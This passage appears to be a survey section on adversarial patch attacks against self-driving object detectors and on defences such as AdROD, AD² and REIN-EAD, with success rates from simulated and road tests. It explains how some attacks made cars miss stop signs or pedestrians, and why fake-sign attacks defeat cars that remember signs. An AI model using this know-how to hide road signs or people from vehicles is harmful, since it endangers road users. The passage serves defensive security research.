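A more practical plan is to make the queries elsewhere. An attacker could buy the same car or obtain its software, develop the patch on a test bench, and use only the finished version on the road. An attacker who cannot get the software can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half of the training data and trained the defended model on the other half. Attacks made on the attacker's copy of one detector fooled the defended model 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed without the defence. However, the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and both models had the same design.

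Attacks built on a substitute model often work less well than attacks built on the target itself. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time, and Deng and colleagues found that attacks transferred between different steering models succeeded about 4% of the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) therefore tests separately whether a defence that fails against an attacker with full access can still stop a weaker one. It covers nine defences and varies the strength of the weaker attacker.

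A developer should report results for an attacker who doesn't know the defence, one who has a substitute model, and one who has the whole system. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. This is reasonable for cars because thousands may run the same software, and an attacker who gets one copy can prepare adversarial patches for all of them.

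## Layered defences tested in driving

A driving system has some protection even without a purpose-built defence. If a patch hides a stop sign in most camera frames, the car may still stop, because its tracker fills short gaps and some cars store a sign in memory once they have detected it. A test of how much a defence adds therefore has to include the tracker and any such memory.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

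Apollo, Baidu's driving software, starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 71% of frames, independently in each frame. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.71⁶, or 13%, so an existing track often survives. But if no track exists yet, the four-detection requirement helps the attacker, because the chance of detecting the sign in four given consecutive frames is only 0.29⁴, or 0.7%. The outcome therefore depends on whether the patch works early in the approach, before a track exists, or only later.

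In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three earlier attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4, and recorded how often four object detectors found the sign in each stretch of road. They then dropped detections at the measured rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, planner and controller drove the car. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 km/h.

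The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and this detector, YOLOv2, could not detect even an unattacked sign more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, it missed the unattacked sign 66.4% of the time. Another attack, on YOLOv3, hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 48 km/h needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker had registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

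Wang and colleagues then designed an attack, SysAdv, that changes which sign sizes the patch is trained on. Earlier attacks trained equally on all sizes. At constant speed, though, the number of frames in which the sign appears about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², because a distant sign grows slowly in the image. SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions and leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop or the sign is still too far away to detect. The car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero with earlier attacks. On YOLOv5, the failure rate was 100% at 56 km/h but only 10% at 40 km/h, where the car can brake later.

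The finding that older attacks caused no violations also depends on the car's settings. At 56 km/h, the car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard and about 36 if it brakes gently. With gentle braking, one older attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings from Autoware, another driving system. It never succeeded with hard braking. Pedestrians were less well protected than the stop line, with an older adversarial T-shirt leading to collisions in 47% of runs and a SysAdv version in 82%. All these attacks assumed full access to the detector.

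### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four production cars. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the patches using substitute models. They tried 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, with three drives each. Two combinations worked on every drive, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the attacks' developers had reported for models other than the one used to design the attack. The cars drove at only 8 km/h, which gave them many more frames in which to detect the sign than they would have at normal road speeds.

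Three of the four cars also turned out to have a long memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign, whereas a tracker typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. A hiding attack on such a car has to work without a break, while a creation attack has to work only once:

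hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creation success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Here m is the number of stretches in the approach, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and fᵢ is the per-frame success rate in stretch i. With five stretches and a rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creation 97%. Applying the formula to measured rates lowered the calculated success rate of the RP₂ sticker attack from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The rate for the strongest hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. A creation attack by the same developers reached 87.6%, or 64.2% on models it was not made for.

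The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it probably overstates how hard hiding is. A patch that works at 25 metres in certain light is more likely than average to work at 20 metres in the same light. If success in one stretch guaranteed success in the rest, both figures in the five-stretch case would be 50%.

Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only vulnerable car had it. The tests checked which sign each car displayed, not whether it braked.

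Memory gives no protection against creation attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that fake signs appeared on the displays of two commercial cars in 97% of drives. The researchers cleared the memory between drives, so no success depended on a sign remembered from an earlier drive.

### How AdROD works

*AdROD*, from August 2026, combines randomly varied detectors with a tracker. It generates the detectors while the car drives, so the attacker has no fixed detector to target. Its tests range from single images to a simulated car stopping at a junction.

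1. A random vector goes into small generator networks. For each layer they change, these networks produce two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer's weights become Θ + BA, where Θ is the original detector's weights. This takes about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for generating all the weights directly.
2. The same random vector sets how to shuffle the pixels within each block of 4 by 4. Each generated detector reads images shuffled in its own way.
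3. Training uses only clean photographs. It minimises the detectors' average error plus a penalty for similarity between their weights, and took about ten hours on one graphics card.

A SysAdv patch on stop signs had an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.5% with neither varied weights nor shuffling, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both. However, accepting every box from any of ten detectors lowered mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.424.

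AdROD has two modes that avoid most of this loss. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. It keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and the ten weaker boxes on which the detectors disagree most. A patch tends to fool some generated detectors and not others, whereas the detectors mostly agree on ordinary false boxes. AdROD-I then adds the boxes that the original detector finds in the unshuffled image.

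AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a Kalman filter. If an object vanishes without first shrinking, the filter predicts its position for three frames. If the object is still missing, AdROD-II runs generated detectors one at a time until one finds it near the predicted position. After repeated failures, it issues a warning and switches the generated detectors off.

### Accuracy and speed

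| Defence | mAP on clean images | Time per image, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 0.539 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on people | 0.539 | 1 |
| LGS | 0.472 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.537 | 6.7 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.557 | 96.6 |
| AdROD-I | 0.541 | 13.11 |
| AdROD-II | not tested | 1.03 when idle, 5.08 on average under attack |

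AdROD-I and the adversarially trained detectors lose almost the same amount of clean accuracy. AdROD-I scores slightly higher on a stricter mAP that requires more precise boxes (0.358, compared with 0.344 and 0.346). AdROD-II has no mAP because its tracker needs video and the test images are still photographs.

On an embedded computer, the Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames a second. AdROD-I processed 5.4, or 185 milliseconds per frame, which misses the usual 100-millisecond target. Under attack, AdROD-II averaged 13.9 frames a second, or 72 milliseconds per frame, which meets the target. But AdROD-II is slowest against the patches that are hardest to counter. If none of the first nine generated detectors finds the missing object, it runs all ten and takes nearly 200 milliseconds, about 13 times as long as the undefended detector.

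### Protection for different objects

The next table gives the ASR in percent for patches added digitally to images. One detector had adversarial training on stop-sign patches only.

| Attacked object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Trained on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP₂ | 70.1 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
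| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, rectangle | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 28.8 |

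Adversarial training gave the best protection for stop signs but almost none for people. With the square patch, its results for people were slightly worse than with no defence. AdROD-I was nearly as good on stop signs and far better on people and cars. SAC worked well against square, noisy patches but did nothing for the stop signs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training, since a developer would normally train with patches on several kinds of object. It may also overstate its effectiveness, because the patches in this table target the undefended detector. A patch made against the adversarially trained detector could succeed more often than 9 to 19% of the time on stop signs. The results are therefore better evidence of how widely each defence works than of how well it withstands an attacker who has studied it.

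Another kind of attack lays a semi-transparent pattern over the whole sign. Against this attack, AdROD had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the adversarially trained detectors when the pattern was at most 30% opaque. All the detectors performed poorly when the pattern was more opaque.

### Tests with real cameras

The researchers printed a SysAdv patch, fixed it to a stop sign on a private road and filmed the sign from a vehicle approaching from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect until the vehicle was 12 metres away, then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The average attack success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. The detector trained on stop-sign patches did about as well, but the one trained on people did much worse.

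AdROD-II's three-frame wait is a compromise. Waiting one frame lowered the ASR to 3.3%, but the extra detectors then switched on almost every time an ordinary detector error made an object briefly disappear. Waiting five frames raised the ASR to 7.9%.

AdROD's results were weaker in a third-party vehicle security challenge. A car drove towards the sign at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. AdROD ran on recordings that the organisers released afterwards, not in the car.

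| Patch | No defence | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for high resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Made for low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of only 29 and 32 frames, about three seconds of video each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But they differ enough from the first road test to suggest that changing the camera matters.

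### Attackers who know AdROD

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew AdROD's design but not the random vectors used during driving. In the strongest cases, the attacker also had AdROD's generator networks. The attacker generated a set of substitute detectors and optimised one patch to fool both these and the original detector. The highest attack success rate against AdROD-I was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch made only against the original detector.

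The attacker reached an attack success rate of 25.7% with two substitute detectors and at most 18.4% with ten. The *AdROD* paper interprets the lower rate as a sign that varied detectors are hard to fool together. An equally plausible explanation is that the search for a patch was too weak. The ten-detector patches hid the sign from the original detector only 22 to 33% of the time, down from 72.8%, even though they were optimised to fool it too. A longer search, or one that kept drawing new substitute detectors, might find a better patch.

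A second attack was also designed to make the detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not flag the hidden object. Adding this goal made the patch less effective at every setting tried. Both attacks targeted AdROD-I. An attacker facing AdROD-II might instead make the sign's box shrink gradually before it vanishes, so that the disappearance looks natural.

### Stopping a simulated car

In the closed-loop test, a simulated car approached an attacked stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and processed 20 frames a second. It began to brake after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. When the sign was not attacked, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD.

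The undefended car did worse under attack as its speed increased. With either mode of AdROD, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed one with AdROD-II but none with AdROD-I.

AdROD-II can act too late because its extra detectors start only after the original detector has found the sign, started a track, and then lost the sign for three frames. The car then needs more detections before it brakes. At 40 km/h, it travels 1.7 metres during the three-frame wait alone. A faster car also gets fewer frames of the sign before the patch takes effect, so the track may never start.

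The delay grows if the computer is busy. At five frames a second, three frames take 0.6 seconds, and the car travels 6.7 metres in that time. When the researchers lowered the frame rate to between 5 and 10 a second, AdROD-II missed more stops at 40 km/h, but AdROD-I still missed none. AdROD-I on the Jetson may therefore be fast enough for this junction, even though it is slower than the 100-millisecond target.

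AdROD-II did better than AdROD-I at 20 to 35 km/h, stopping the car slightly farther from the line. Once switched on, AdROD-II follows the lost sign closely, while AdROD-I responds only when the generated detectors disagree enough.

### What AdROD leaves out

AdROD protects only real objects that an attacker tries to hide, mislabel or misplace. It has no defence against a fake sign, and AdROD-I might make one more likely to get through, because it keeps some weak boxes on which its detectors disagree. AdROD-II also cannot protect an object that the original detector has never found. The paper suggests running the extra detectors periodically for this case, but does not test this.

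AdROD's developers ran all the evaluations, including those on the third-party recordings, and the driving test covered one manoeuvre with one kind of patch.

AdROD also doesn't test adversarial training and a run-time defence together. It starts from an ordinary detector and uses adversarially trained detectors only as baselines. AdROD adds random changes to an existing detector's weights, so a developer could apply it to an adversarially trained detector instead. Training might then protect stop signs while AdROD covers other objects. But the adversarially trained detector lost 2.3 points of clean mAP and AdROD-I lost 2.1, and the combined loss could be larger than either.

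### An attack detector for end-to-end models

End-to-end driving models may not output boxes for a tracker to follow, and AdROD-II's trigger would not work without them. *AD²* instead checks the images themselves for inconsistencies. A small network reduces each image from three overlapping cameras to 64 numbers. One attention module compares these summaries across the three views, and a second compares the current frames with the previous ones. The detector then labels the images as clean, blurred by sound, disturbed by electromagnetic interference, or altered to contain ghost objects.

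The closed-loop part of the study measured the damage from these attacks with a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Blurring every frame cut the scores of two driving models, Transfuser from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser from 74 to 1.5. The attacks did not affect the cars' other sensors, but those sensors were not enough to keep the cars safe. Some results look like chance, though. Severe interference left Transfuser's score at 100 when applied to every fourth frame, but lowered it to 21.6 when applied to every eleventh.

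*AD²* tested its attack detector separately, on recorded frames from a route not used in training. The detector labelled every frame correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, labelled 98.1% correctly. Two methods trained only on clean images caught the blur but could not tell the other two attacks from clean frames. The *AD²* detector's perfect score therefore probably depends on training with the same attacks. Since the detector never ran in the driving loop, the study does not show whether its alarms would have prevented a crash.

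### Changing the viewpoint

REIN-EAD, a defence by Yang and colleagues that moves the camera, has also been tested in a driving simulator. One network combines each new view with information from earlier ones, and another chooses where to move the camera next. Training rewards moves that make the first network more certain and more accurate.

The simulated test used 41 vehicle models with a patch on the side. The undefended detector had an average precision (AP, from 0 to 100) of 81.0 on clean vehicles and between 28 and 39 under four attacks. With the REIN-EAD defence, AP was 83.2 on clean vehicles and 82 to 83 under attack. The best of the other defences, an adversarially trained patch remover, scored 75 to 76 against three of the attacks but 40.5 against a camouflage pattern. The test measured only detection, and no car steered or braked in response to the results.

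A moving car sees an object from new angles without choosing them, and an experiment on face recognition gives some idea of how much the extra views help. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded 98% of the time. Moving the camera at random and pooling the views lowered this only to 77%, because the attack was designed to work from many angles. A network trained to combine views lowered it to 31%, and letting the system choose its views lowered it to 11%. Most of the benefit came from learning to combine the views, which a car could do while staying in its lane.

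REIN-EAD's protection was weaker against an attacker who knew about it. In a test on classifying scanned objects, attacks that did not account for the defence succeeded 2 to 4% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time. Adaptive attacks against the other defences in that test succeeded 45 to 100% of the time.
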